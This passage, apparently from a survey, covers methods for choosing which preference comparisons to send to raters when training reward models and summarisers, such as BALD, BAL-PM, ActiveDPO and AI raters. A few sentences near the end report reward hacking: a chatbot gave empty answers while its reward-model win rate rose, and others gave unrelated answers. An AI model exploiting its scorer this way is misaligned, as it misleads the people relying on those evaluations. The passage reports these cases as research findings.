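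Greatest variance picks the comparison on which the members' predictions differ most. Suppose three members all give the first summary a 50% chance of winning. The variance is zero, so the summaries are probably about equally good and another rating would teach the model little. If the members instead predict 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is still 50% but the variance is about 0.11. Uncertainty sampling ranks the two cases equally, but greatest variance would pick the second.

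Thompson sampling picks one member at random and selects the comparison for which that member predicts the highest reward. The method comes from problems in which each choice earns a reward, such as deciding which advert to show. It tries options that might be the best, and the random choice of member keeps it from settling on one option too early. This makes it more like expected improvement than like the other two rules here.

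Gleave and Irving ran each rule with five random seeds and measured accuracy on held-out TL;DR comparisons and on summaries of news articles. None of the rules was significantly better than random selection on either. The same was true when they selected only 1,024 comparisons.

The test could probably have detected only a large benefit. Even when trained on the whole pool, the same model agreed with raters only 61.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3 points across five runs. If the smaller runs varied as much, a rule would have had to beat random selection by about 3.5 points for the difference to be statistically significant. At OpenAI's rate of 1.1 points per doubling of the ratings, random selection would need about nine times as many ratings to gain that much. The test could easily have missed a rule that halved the number of ratings needed.

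### Why disagreement between models was a weak guide

Gleave and Irving blame the failure of uncertainty sampling on irreducible noise. The reward model's probabilities were fairly accurate. When it gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, raters chose that summary about 70% of the time. A prediction near 50% therefore often meant that raters would disagree. Similarly, APRIL's uncertainty rule had lost most of its advantage when tested with the simulated reader that made most of its mistakes on close pairs.

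Selecting the comparisons with the greatest variance was supposed to avoid this, so its failure needs another explanation. The ensemble's uncertainty might be a poor guide to its errors, variance might be the wrong measure of disagreement for choosing comparisons, or the comparisons might all be about equally useful. To test the first possibility, Gleave and Irving needed to know the true probability that raters would choose each summary, which human data can't provide.

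They therefore created a simulated rater. They trained one reward model on all the human ratings and treated its predictions as the truth. If this model gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, the simulated rater chose that summary 70% of the time. They then trained ensembles on some of these simulated ratings. Because the researchers knew the true probabilities for each comparison, they could measure an ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its prediction and those probabilities.

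If variance tracked reducible uncertainty well, it would be highest where error was highest. The rank correlation between variance and error was only 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42. The researchers calculated that variance explained no more than 13% of the variation in error.

If variance and error follow bell curves once converted to ranks, choosing the best of 16 with a correlation of 0.36 would, on average, select a comparison with a larger error than roughly 68% of the pool. Random selection would give 50%, and a perfect guide 94%. The rule should therefore find somewhat more errors than chance, but this advantage might add less than a point of accuracy, too little to detect with five runs.

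Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike. All of them began with the same pretrained model, so if that model handles a certain kind of sentence badly, every member may make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confidence. Fine-tuning needs relatively few ratings because it stays close to the pretrained model, which also limits how much the members can differ.

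This explanation is plausible but untested, since the researchers didn't compare their ensemble with one built from separately pretrained models. Training the members on different halves of the data helped a little, though not significantly, and adding members helped more. The researchers suggest that thousands of members might be enough. To make that practical, a developer could generate the members' parameters from random noise, or adjust only a small part of each model.

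Better uncertainty estimates could also help when training the summariser. A developer could lower the reward for summaries that the ensemble's members score differently, which would discourage the summariser from exploiting the reward model's errors. This would fail when all the members overrated the same summary.

### What a fixed pool leaves out

Gleave and Irving warn that their experiment may understate the value of active selection, because their rules could choose only from pairs of summaries that OpenAI had already collected. That pool might contain few pairs that expose a particular weakness, such as swapping the roles of two people. A developer with access to raters could generate new pairs for that purpose.

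Random selection might also be unusually hard to beat in summarisation. Reddit posts cover many subjects, but judging summaries is a narrower task than judging open-ended conversation, so a random sample may already contain most of the information needed to train the reward model. A 2024 method from Oxford still beat random selection on the same data by considering both uncertainty and variety when choosing comparisons.

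Active selection worked better elsewhere. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used a rule much like greatest variance to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs, and it reduced the number of comparisons needed in about three quarters of the tasks. Most earlier work on ensembles trained each model from scratch, which lets the models differ more. But the benefit in 2017 also varied widely from task to task, so the difference in training may not fully explain the better results.

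Gleave and Irving propose a way to estimate how much any selection rule could gain on the TL;DR comparisons. A researcher would repeatedly add whichever comparison most improved accuracy on held-out data, using the hidden ratings to find it. These ratings wouldn't be available to a real strategy, but the result would give an approximate upper limit. If that limit were only slightly better than random selection, improving the ensemble would be a waste of effort.

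## Oxford's 2024 method: combining uncertainty with variety among posts

Developers usually send comparisons to raters in large batches, but most active selection rules score each comparison separately. A batch of the most uncertain comparisons can therefore contain many that would teach the reward model the same thing. Melo and colleagues at the University of Oxford blamed this redundancy for the disappointing results of earlier attempts. Their method, BAL-PM (Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling), selects uncertain comparisons from posts that differ from those in the comparisons already rated. On the TL;DR comparisons, it needed a third fewer ratings than random selection to train an equally good reward model, as measured by log-likelihood.

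### Measuring disagreement with BALD

BAL-PM measures uncertainty with BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), a score that Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. It estimates how much one rating would reduce the model's uncertainty about its own parameters. The direct way to calculate this is to update the model for each possible answer to each comparison, which would take 185,716 updates for the 92,858 TL;DR comparisons. Houlsby and colleagues used the fact that the same quantity can be written in terms of the current model's predictions:

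BALD = h(average of p) − average of h(p)

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

With an ensemble, p is the probability that one member gives to the first summary winning, and the averages run over all the members. The function h is the entropy of a rating, which measures how unpredictable it is. Entropy is zero when the answer is certain and about 0.693 when it is 50–50. (The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm version of the bit.)

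The first term is the total uncertainty about the rating. The second is the noise that the members predict when their parameters are taken as correct. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the reducible uncertainty. The table shows this calculation for four cases, along with the variance, which DeepMind's researchers used to measure disagreement in 2022.

| Members' predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD | Variance |
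|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.245 | 0.107 |
| 0.50, 0.60 | 0.688 | 0.683 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 0.89, 0.99 | 0.227 | 0.201 | 0.026 | 0.0025 |

Uncertainty sampling ranks the first two cases equally. Like variance, BALD ranks the second higher, because at least two of the three members must be wrong there and a rating would help show which.

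The last two cases have the same variance, but BALD scores the second about five times higher. If one member gives the first summary an 11% chance of losing and another gives it 1%, a single loss is strong evidence for the 11% estimate. A rating gives much less evidence about whether the true probability is 50% or 60%. BALD is therefore a better measure than variance of how informative a rating would be, but it depends just as heavily on the ensemble's members disagreeing on the right comparisons.

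### Why the highest scores make a poor batch

Houlsby and colleagues designed BALD to choose one item at a time, with the model learning from each answer before the next choice. Waiting for each answer would be impractical with a hundred raters working in parallel. Scoring the whole pool once and sending out the highest-scoring comparisons would avoid the wait, but it would repeatedly count information that the comparisons share.

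Suppose the pool contains two copies of a comparison for which the three members predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Each copy scores 0.245 nats. Rating both gives 0.397 nats of information about which member is right, less than the 0.491 nats obtained by adding their scores, because the first rating already provides some of the information in the second. With ten copies, the scores would add up to 2.45 nats, although the ratings can't provide more than ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, of information about which of three members is right.

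Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) demonstrated this problem in *BatchBALD*. They filled the pool with three slightly different copies of each image from MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Choosing the ten images with the highest BALD scores in each round then worked less well than choosing at random.

Their remedy, also called BatchBALD, calculates how much information all the ratings in a batch would provide together. It builds the batch one item at a time, adding whichever item most increases the total, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total. On ordinary MNIST, BatchBALD typically needed 200 labelled images to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 250 when images were chosen by highest BALD score.

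The drawback is the amount of computation. In *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) found that BatchBALD took more than nine minutes to choose 10 images from a pool of 10,000, and more than eight hours to choose 500. Picking the highest-scoring images took 0.2 seconds.

They proposed a cheaper fix, which is to draw the batch at random but favour high scores. If s is an item's BALD score and r is its rank in the pool, the chance of drawing it is proportional to one of three quantities:

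PowerBALD: s^c

SoftmaxBALD: exp(c × s)

SoftRankBALD: 1 / r^c

The setting c controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. With c at 1, PowerBALD is ten times as likely to draw a comparison that scores 0.245 as one that scores 0.0245, and it never draws one that scores zero. Drawing at random breaks up clusters of near-duplicates, because only some of them enter the batch. But none of the three rules checks whether two items are alike.

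The TL;DR pool is especially prone to this problem because it has more than six rows for each post. An ensemble that disagrees about one pair of summaries of an unusual post will often disagree about the post's other pairs too. Some rows probably also record different people's votes on the same comparison. BALD gives these rows identical scores, so a rule that selects the highest-scoring rows will tend to select them all.

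### How BAL-PM builds a batch

BAL-PM starts with a large language model that reads the posts and summaries and converts them into features, which are long lists of numbers that represent their content. The language model stays frozen, meaning that training never changes it, so it only has to process each text once. The rest of the method repeats for each batch:

1. An ensemble of small networks called adapters learns from all the ratings so far. Each adapter turns the features of a summary into a reward, and the difference between two rewards gives a Bradley–Terry probability.
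2. The program calculates a BALD score for every comparison in the pool from the adapters' predictions.
3. It also estimates how thinly people's ratings cover the region around each post, using the distances between posts in the space of features. A post scores highly if it has few rated posts near it.
4. It adds the two scores and picks the comparison with the highest total.
5. It counts that post as covered, recalculates the coverage scores, and picks again until the batch is full. Raters then judge the batch.

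The total in the fourth step is

score(x, y₁, y₂) = BALD(x, y₁, y₂) + λ × sparsity(x)

where x is the post, y₁ and y₂ are the summaries, and λ sets how much variety counts. The sparsity score comes from a standard way of estimating entropy. Entropy can describe how widely a set of points is spread as well as how unpredictable a rating is, and nearest-neighbour methods estimate it from the logarithms of the distances between neighbouring points. Choosing posts that are far from their neighbours raises the entropy of the whole set.

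The fifth step prevents near-duplicates. Coverage depends only on which posts are in the batch, so the program can update it immediately, whereas the BALD scores can't change until the raters have answered and the adapters have been trained on their answers.

For example, suppose two comparisons of the same post have BALD scores of 0.245 and 0.240, and a comparison of a very different post has 0.200. If the method adds 0.100 for an uncovered post, it picks the first comparison, which has the highest total at 0.345. That post is now covered, so the addition might fall to 0.020, giving the second comparison a total of 0.260. The method picks the third comparison next because its total is still 0.300. A rule based on BALD alone would have picked both comparisons of the first post.

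BAL-PM assumes that ratings of similar posts teach similar things, whereas BatchBALD calculates how much two ratings overlap. BAL-PM's approach takes much less computation, but its assumption isn't always true. Two comparisons of one post may test quite different skills, such as spotting a missing detail and spotting swapped roles. BAL-PM measures variety only among posts, so it discourages the second comparison even when it tests a different skill.

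### How many ratings it saved

Melo and colleagues used all 92,858 rows of OpenAI's released training split as the pool. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and measured the average log-likelihood of held-out ratings.

BAL-PM needed 33% fewer ratings than random selection to reach the same log-likelihood on held-out TL;DR comparisons, and 68% fewer on comparisons between summaries of news articles. BAL-PM also outperformed PowerBALD and its two variants.

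The pool contained only Reddit posts, so the news test measured how well the reward model handled unfamiliar kinds of text. That may be why the saving was larger. About two thirds of OpenAI's posts dealt with relationships, and a random sample has the same imbalance. A rule that favours posts unlike those already chosen will select more of the other third, which probably helps with news.

BALD alone did no better than random selection on TL;DR. Only about 70% of the comparisons in its batches came from distinct posts, compared with nearly all of those in BAL-PM's batches. This is consistent with BALD wasting ratings on repeated posts.

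DeepMind's 2022 test could easily have missed a saving of this size, but the saving would still matter to a developer. If each rating takes five minutes, cutting the number of ratings from 10,000 to 6,700 saves about 275 hours of work.

The saving from careful selection stayed between 31% and 33% when the researchers used base models with 70 billion and 140 billion parameters. It might have been expected to shrink, because a better language model's features would already contain most of what the reward model needs. Freezing the base model made these tests practical, since only the adapters needed retraining after each batch.

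### How much variety achieves alone

BALD measures uncertainty in the same way as BAL-PM but saved nothing, so BAL-PM's saving of a third depended on adding variety. Variety alone might even account for the saving. Gleave and Irving had suspected that the members of their ensemble were too alike to disagree usefully, and BAL-PM's adapters may be even more alike because they all share the same features.

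Avoiding repeated posts within a batch can't be the whole explanation, because random selection already does this. If every post had the same number of rows, about 99% of the comparisons in a random batch of 300 would come from distinct posts. BALD's 70% is well below that, but BAL-PM has little room to improve on random selection here.

Repeats build up over many batches, though. Of 10,000 random choices, about a quarter would be comparisons for a post that people had already rated. BAL-PM avoids many of these, so part of its saving may come from the way this pool repeats its 14,767 posts. A developer collecting new ratings can avoid repeats without active selection by sending raters one random pair of summaries for each post. BAL-PM's advantage over that rule could be smaller than 33%.

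More direct evidence on variety comes from chatbot answers. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compared eight selection methods, including random selection, BatchBALD, a rule based only on uncertainty and a rule based only on variety. They also tested D-optimality, a method from classical statistics that combines the two. It extends the idea of Fisher information from one feature to many:

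score(batch) = determinant of Σ p(1 − p) × Δ Δᵀ

For each comparison in the batch, Δ is the list of differences between the two answers' features, and p is the predicted chance that the first answer wins. With one feature, Δ is a single number d, and each term is d² × p(1 − p), the information from a single rating. With several features, the determinant is large only if the batch provides information about all of them.

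Suppose a reward model has two features and there are two comparisons, each with a 50–50 outcome. If both pairs differ by 1 on the first feature and not at all on the second, the determinant is 0.5 × 0 = 0, because neither comparison provides information about the second feature. If one pair differs by 1 on only the first feature and the other by 1 on only the second, the determinant is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The rule therefore avoids redundant comparisons without a separate variety score. The variety-only rule uses the same formula without p(1 − p), so it doesn't account for how predictable each rating is.

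Shen and colleagues tested these methods on prompts from HH-RLHF with three language models. In each round, a method chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates, and an existing reward model rated them. The researchers then checked how well the new reward model ranked 500 answers to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was. D-optimality and a version of it that also accounted for earlier ratings did better than the other methods, including the variety-only rule, and their results varied less between runs. Both also worked better with smaller batches, which let the new reward model learn from new ratings sooner.

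*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which also used Anthropic's HH data, found that the value of variety changed over time. Choosing only for variety did best at the start but then stalled, while choosing only by uncertainty started slowly. A rule that combined them avoided both problems. This makes sense because an ensemble trained on very few ratings can't reliably estimate its own uncertainty, so it's better to use the first ratings on varied comparisons. Later, a variety-only rule keeps selecting comparisons whose ratings the reward model could already predict.

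So variety probably accounts for much of BAL-PM's early advantage, and uncertainty for more of its later advantage. Neither of these studies used summaries, and Shen and colleagues simulated their raters, so the balance between the two could be different on the TL;DR comparisons.

### From this test to a real project

A rule that rewards variety may favour odd inputs because they are rare. A post full of code or random characters is far from every other post, so it gets a high sparsity score even if it is of little use for learning what makes a good summary. OpenAI had already filtered its posts, which limits this problem in the TL;DR pool. A developer starting from raw text would need to do similar cleaning.

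The developer would also have to choose λ, the weight on variety, before seeing any results. Researchers can test many settings on the TL;DR pool because the hidden ratings already exist. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) objects to rules that add variety by hand because they often need tuning for each dataset, and a real project collects its data only once. Earlier work had found that a default setting of 1 was good enough for the randomised rules, but this study's experiments did not support that.

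Freezing the language model also differs from normal practice. OpenAI trained its whole reward model on the ratings, which lets the features change. Comparisons that are useful for training small adapters may be less useful for a reward model that can also learn new features. Shen and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, because it relies on the language model's features already capturing what people care about.

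Measuring performance by log-likelihood may also overstate how large the saving would be in practice. Suppose the better summary's reward should be 1 higher in every comparison, so that raters choose it 73% of the time. A reward model that triples every gap would predict 95%. Its log-likelihood would be −0.86, worse than the −0.69 from always guessing 50%, while a reward model with the correct gaps would get −0.58. Yet both models rank every pair the same way, and a developer could correct the inflated scores by tripling the KL penalty. Any part of BAL-PM's advantage that comes from better-calibrated probabilities may therefore not lead to better summaries.

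Melo and colleagues didn't train a summariser on the ratings that BAL-PM selected, and a better reward model doesn't always produce a better language model. For example, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a later system for collecting comparisons of chatbot answers, compared the pairing rule from the UltraFeedback dataset with random pairing on the same prompts. The UltraFeedback rule raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2 by 0.287, compared with 0.278 for random pairing. But the chatbot trained on the random pairs improved more, by an average of 0.046 across four tests, compared with 0.036. These differences are small and could be partly due to chance.

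## Choosing comparisons while training the summariser directly

BAL-PM and most earlier rules chose comparisons to improve a reward model, so it was unclear whether the summariser would improve too. DPO trains the summariser directly on the comparisons. A selection rule can then use the summariser's predictions, and researchers can judge the rule by the resulting summaries. Such rules have helped small summarisers trained on a few hundred ratings, but their advantage often shrinks or disappears with larger models. All the tests used simulated raters.

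### The reward inside the summariser

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the formula for the ideal summariser under a KL penalty. That formula gives the best summariser for a known reward. Rearranging it gives the reward for which a known summariser π would be the best:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible summary of the post, so it is very expensive to estimate. But it is the same for any two summaries of one post, and the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward:

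r̂(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

DPO's loss, −log σ(βm), is the usual reward-model loss applied to implicit rewards, because βm is the chosen summary's implicit reward minus the rejected one's.

Suppose β is 0.2, and training has made one summary ten times as probable as it was under the starting model and halved the probability of another. The implicit rewards differ by 0.2 × ln 20, or about 0.6, which corresponds to a 65% chance that a rater prefers the first summary. A selection rule can calculate this probability for any pair without training a second model.

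Each comparison changes the summariser by an amount that depends partly on how wrong its prediction was. In the gradient of the loss, a comparison has the weight

weight = σ(r̂(x, rejected) − r̂(x, chosen))

The weight is about 0.05 if the summariser favoured the chosen summary by 3, and about 0.95 if it favoured the rejected one by 3. A tie gets a weight of 0.5 whichever summary the rater picks.

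On the TL;DR comparisons, DPO did at least as well as PPO. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's, and people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. PPO can train on any number of new posts without further human ratings, because the reward model scores its summaries. Standard DPO trains only on pairs that someone has rated, so the choice of pairs affects it more directly.

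### Choosing fresh pairs by implicit reward

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, combined DPO with active selection. They started from an 805-million-parameter model that had already learned to imitate reference summaries. Each round had four steps:

1. Draw 2,048 Reddit posts at random and have the current summariser write two summaries of each.
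2. Score the posts or pairs with a selection rule and keep the top 128.
3. Ask GPT-4 which summary in each pair is better.
4. Return to the starting model and train it with DPO on all the ratings so far.

One rule used entropy, here a measure of how unpredictable the model's summary of a post is. The program estimated it from N = 8 sample summaries:

entropy(x) ≈ − (1/N) × sum of log π(yₙ | x)

High entropy means the model spreads its probability over many possible summaries. The model may be unable to identify what matters in the post, or the post may allow many equally good summaries. The calculation also adds the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so it tends to favour posts that lead to longer summaries.

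The other rule used the certainty of the implied preference:

certainty(x, y₁, y₂) = |r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)|

Muldrew and colleagues select the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, which is the opposite of uncertainty sampling. They aim to find pairs where the summariser strongly favours the wrong summary, since DPO gives those the most weight. When they checked the selected pairs, they found many such errors, whereas random selection gave a fairly even spread of predictions.

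The weights alone don't fully explain why this would help, because the rule also selects pairs where the summariser is confidently right, and these have almost no weight. A pair with a wide gap has a higher average weight than a tie only if the summariser is wrong more than half the time. Another possible reason is that summaries with very different implicit rewards tend to differ more in content, so these pairs may be easier to judge and change the model more.

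The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained summariser's summary to the reference, averaged over nine training runs. The random baseline also used fresh pairs in each round, so the differences come from how the pairs were chosen.

| Ratings | Random | Entropy | Certainty | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
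| 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

The certainty rule couldn't have helped in the first round, because the summariser was still identical to the starting model and every implicit reward was therefore zero. By 512 ratings, the rule led random selection by 4 points, with a standard error of about 1.5. That lead is unlikely to be chance alone, but it may overstate the benefit because it is one of the two largest among twelve comparisons. The certainty rule scored higher with 384 ratings than random selection did with 512.

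To combine the rules, the program drew 8,192 posts, kept the 2,048 with the highest entropy, and then chose 128 pairs by certainty. This did not consistently improve on certainty alone on TL;DR. It added about 2 points at the two largest sizes on a second task, which was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Muldrew and colleagues recommend certainty alone because it is simpler.

### Fresh pairs or better choices?

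Every version in Muldrew's test had fresh pairs, so the test doesn't show how much those pairs contributed. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of using DPO on TL;DR: with a fixed set of pairs, with fresh pairs chosen passively, and with fresh pairs chosen actively. The summarisers had 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and a reward model acted as the rater.

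Generating new pairs helped at every model size. Choosing among them with Muldrew's method also helped a lot at 1 billion parameters, but at 6.9 billion it did almost exactly as well as passive selection. Nearly all of the largest model's gain therefore came from generating new pairs.

The researchers' own method, SEA, chooses comparisons differently and did help at all three sizes. It trains an ensemble of small reward models on top of a frozen language model. For each post, the summariser writes several candidates. SEA picks one ensemble member at random and takes the candidate that member scores highest. It pairs this with the candidate for which the members disagree most about which of the two would win. SEA reached the same win rates as passive selection with between a fifth and a half as many ratings.

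Some of that saving did not come from selection, because SEA also trains the summariser on pairs labelled by the ensemble instead of by people. When Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately on the smallest model, active choice improved on passive choice, and adding the ensemble's labels improved the result further.

Choosing comparisons only by the ensemble's disagreement produced a worse summariser than SEA's rule, which makes sure that one of the two summaries looks good. Choosing two summaries that both looked good produced an even worse one, probably because such summaries are too similar for DPO to improve the summariser much.

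Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from Muldrew's approach on chatbot tasks. They tested the combined version, which Muldrew and colleagues hadn't recommended, with four models of up to 7 billion parameters. In one test of harmless answers, with GPT-5 mini as rater and judge, the actively trained model won 66% of the time and the randomly trained one 85%. The approach's clearest benefit was stability. One small model lost an average of 12 points on general tests in three runs with random selection, but less than half a point with active selection.

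Oh and colleagues also object that the rule took about 20 times as long per round, 181 seconds against 9. The extra time matters when the rater is a program, but with human raters, three more minutes of computing would be worthwhile if it saved even one five-minute rating. The lack of improvement is therefore the bigger objection.

### Choosing by what a rating would change

The certainty rule depends on the summariser making confident mistakes. As training corrects them, the rule selects more pairs that the summariser already ranks correctly. Lin, Verma and colleagues suggest in *ActiveDPO* (2025) that this is why Muldrew's rule did well in the first round with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 but later did worse than random selection.

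Their own rule, also called ActiveDPO, looks at how a comparison would change the model. The gradient of the implicit reward, ∇r̂, lists how strongly each of the model's parameters affects a summary's reward. For two summaries, let

g = ∇r̂(x, y₁) − ∇r̂(x, y₂)

This is the direction in which a rating of the pair would push the parameters. The rule selects the pair with the highest

score = √(gᵀ V⁻¹ g), where V = sum of g gᵀ over the pairs already selected

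V records how much earlier comparisons have covered each direction. Suppose the total is 4 in one direction and 1 in another. A new pair with a gradient difference of 1 in the first direction scores √(1/4), or 0.5, while a pair with the same difference in the second scores 1. The program updates V after each choice, so a batch doesn't fill up with similar pairs.

The researchers justify the rule with a theorem. Under certain conditions, the error in the predicted difference between two rewards is at most a constant times this score, plus a small term. The proof covers very wide, fully connected neural networks. The researchers argue, without a full proof, that the theorem extends to the transformers used as language models.

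The rule closely resembles the variety-only method that Shen and colleagues tested on chatbot answers, but it uses gradients in place of fixed features. Like that method, it doesn't account for how predictable a rating is. Its advantage is that the gradients come from the model being trained. To check whether that matters, the ActiveDPO researchers trained two versions of one model on different examples, then trained each on the same three sets of comparisons. The set that was best for one version was the worst for the other, so comparisons that suit one summariser may not suit another.

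Gradients for a whole language model are too large to store for thousands of pairs, so ActiveDPO calculates them only for a small set of added parameters and compresses each one to 8,192 numbers. It also scales them to the same magnitude, because longer texts tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour shorter texts. On TL;DR this scaling made little difference, probably because the summaries are all similar in length.

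In each round, the program drew 1,000 prompts, generated three answers to each and selected 50 of the 3,000 possible pairs. A public reward model rated the selected pairs. The tests used TL;DR and a question-answering dataset, and models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. ActiveDPO generally produced answers with higher average rewards than random selection, Muldrew's rule and an older method called APO. Its win rates were also generally higher in the last few rounds.

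The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the researchers published these results only as curves, and each point is based on answers to just 100 prompts. In one case the methods performed about equally by the end, which Lin, Verma and colleagues attribute to larger models being less sensitive to the choice of data. ActiveDPO generated new answers each round while APO kept the original ones, so the comparison with random selection is a better guide to what choosing comparisons adds.

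### Choosing pairs from thirty models

All these methods choose between answers from one model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* instead collects answers to each prompt from 30 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and selects two for comparison. Every prompt gets one comparison, so the rules determine only which answers the rater sees. An ensemble of reward models predicts each answer's quality with a margin of error. A large language model, Qwen 3 235B, acts as the rater.

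The table compares seven ways of choosing the pair. The quality gap is the difference between the rater's average scores for the chosen and rejected answers, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last two columns show how much training on the pairs improved a chatbot's average score on four tests and a reward model's score on RewardBench 2.

| Pair selected | Quality gap | Chatbot trained with DPO | Reward model |
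|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that may be the best (DTS) | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Best cautious estimate and its closest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| One likely best, one likely worst (DRTS) | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
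| A large Qwen model against a small one (DeltaQwen) | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The three established active rules all did worse than random selection for DPO. DTS and MaxMinLCB picked excellent answers but paired them with others almost as good. The two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, favour pairs with a wide gap in quality. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by these rules produced better chatbots than training on 60,000 chosen at random.

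When the researchers repeated the process with five random seeds, the benefit for DPO persisted, with average gains of 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB. For reward models, the benefit disappeared because average gains fell to 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, almost the same as the single result for random selection. Random pairs also did much better when the researchers replaced DPO with two related training methods, but only with large datasets.

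DeltaQwen gave the best DPO result. It needs no ratings because it always treats the larger model's answer as the better one. A chatbot could therefore improve a great deal on these tests by learning to tell strong models' answers from weak models' answers. Learning which of two competent summaries people prefer is a different problem.

The tasks also differ from summarising. The prompts are general requests to a chatbot, and the tests cover mathematics, following instructions, avoiding common falsehoods and overall appeal. Answers to such prompts from very different models can vary widely in quality. Two short summaries of a Reddit post by the same summariser usually differ much less, so a rule that selects pairs with large quality gaps would have fewer to choose from. A developer could add summaries from other models to create larger gaps, but the improvement would then come partly from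 the new summaries.

### What simulated raters leave out

Simulated ratings are hard to avoid because each DPO run generates new pairs that nobody has rated. Gleave and Irving could use stored human ratings because their pairs already existed. Repeating Muldrew's comparison of certainty-based and random selection with human raters would take 9,216 ratings, assuming nine runs per method and 512 ratings per run. At five minutes each, that is about 770 hours of work, not counting the time to judge the finished summaries.

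Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model used as a rater always gives the same answer for the same pair. If it scores two summaries 1.00 and 1.01, it picks the second every time, while people would split almost evenly. Tests with such a rater therefore make rules that select close pairs look better than they are. For this reason, they also ran a test with GPT-4o mini as the rater.

The certainty rule is vulnerable to careless mistakes on easy pairs. Suppose the summariser ranks every selected pair correctly with a gap of 3, and a tired rater picks the worse summary 5% of the time. Each mistake has a training weight of about 0.95 and each correct rating about 0.05, so the mistakes make up about half of the total weight. The rater in these experiments was a program, which doesn't make mistakes from tiredness, so the experiments can't show how much this would matter.

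GPT-4 is a more realistic rater, but it is still more consistent than a group of people. Muldrew and colleagues found that it repeated its own choice more than 90% of the time in a check on 50 pairs. Rafailov and colleagues found that, on summaries by DPO and PPO, it agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, depending on its instructions, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time. That makes it a reasonable substitute for one more person, but its errors can be systematic. With simple instructions, it preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did and gave DPO a win rate of 47%, compared with 58% from people. When its instructions asked for concision, the win rate it gave rose to 54%.

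Simulated raters also have weaknesses that training can exploit. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, a chatbot began giving empty answers to all 16 prompts in a sample, while its win rate according to the reward model rose above 70%. In another set of runs, where the rater was a newer version of the reward model that ActiveDPO used to rate TL;DR summaries, some chatbots gave answers unrelated to the question. ActiveDPO used the same reward model to rate pairs and to score the results, and Muldrew and colleagues used GPT-4 for both, so neither test could reliably distinguish better summaries from ones that merely suited the rater. The sample summaries that Muldrew and colleagues print are sensible, so their summariser had probably not collapsed in this way.

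Human raters take shortcuts, such as the preference for copied sentences that misled OpenAI in 2019. A simulated rater would reproduce that preference only if it had learned it from human ratings.

The experiments also count every rating as equally expensive. A rule that favours long summaries or pairs that are hard to choose between would make the work slower and more tiring, so cutting ratings by a third could cut wages by less than a third. Small rounds also cause delays. Ten people could finish 128 five-minute ratings in just over an hour, but they would then have to wait for the summariser to retrain and write the next set of pairs.

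## Sending people only the comparisons an AI rater probably got wrong

In the DPO experiments, AI raters only stood in for people. A developer can also combine the two, having a language model rate every comparison and people correct a selected few. The developer then tries to select the comparisons that the AI rater got wrong. This can save a lot of human work if the mistakes are random, but people may never see a mistake that the AI rater makes every time.

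### What AI ratings achieved alone

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which first appeared in 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained one summariser on OpenAI's human ratings of the TL;DR comparisons and another on ratings of the same comparisons by PaLM 2 L, a large Google language model. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) People preferred the summariser trained on AI ratings to the starting model 71% of the time, and the one trained on human ratings 73% of the time. When the two were compared directly, each was preferred 50% of the time. After a correction for length, the preference rates over the starting model fell to 59% and 61%, and the summariser trained on AI ratings won 47% of the direct comparisons.

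PaLM 2 L made the same choice as OpenAI's raters 78% of the time. People had agreed with one another about as often in OpenAI's checks, but the AI's test was easier because Lee and colleagues used only comparisons where the human rater had been very confident.

An AI rating cost an estimated $0.06 and a human one $0.67, at 2023 prices. Training a summariser on both kinds of rating brought no benefit over using human ratings alone. It beat the starting model 71% of the time, against 74% with human ratings alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI's ratings may have added little because it appears to have rated comparisons that people had already judged, rather than dividing the comparisons with them.

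### How RLTHF looks for mistakes

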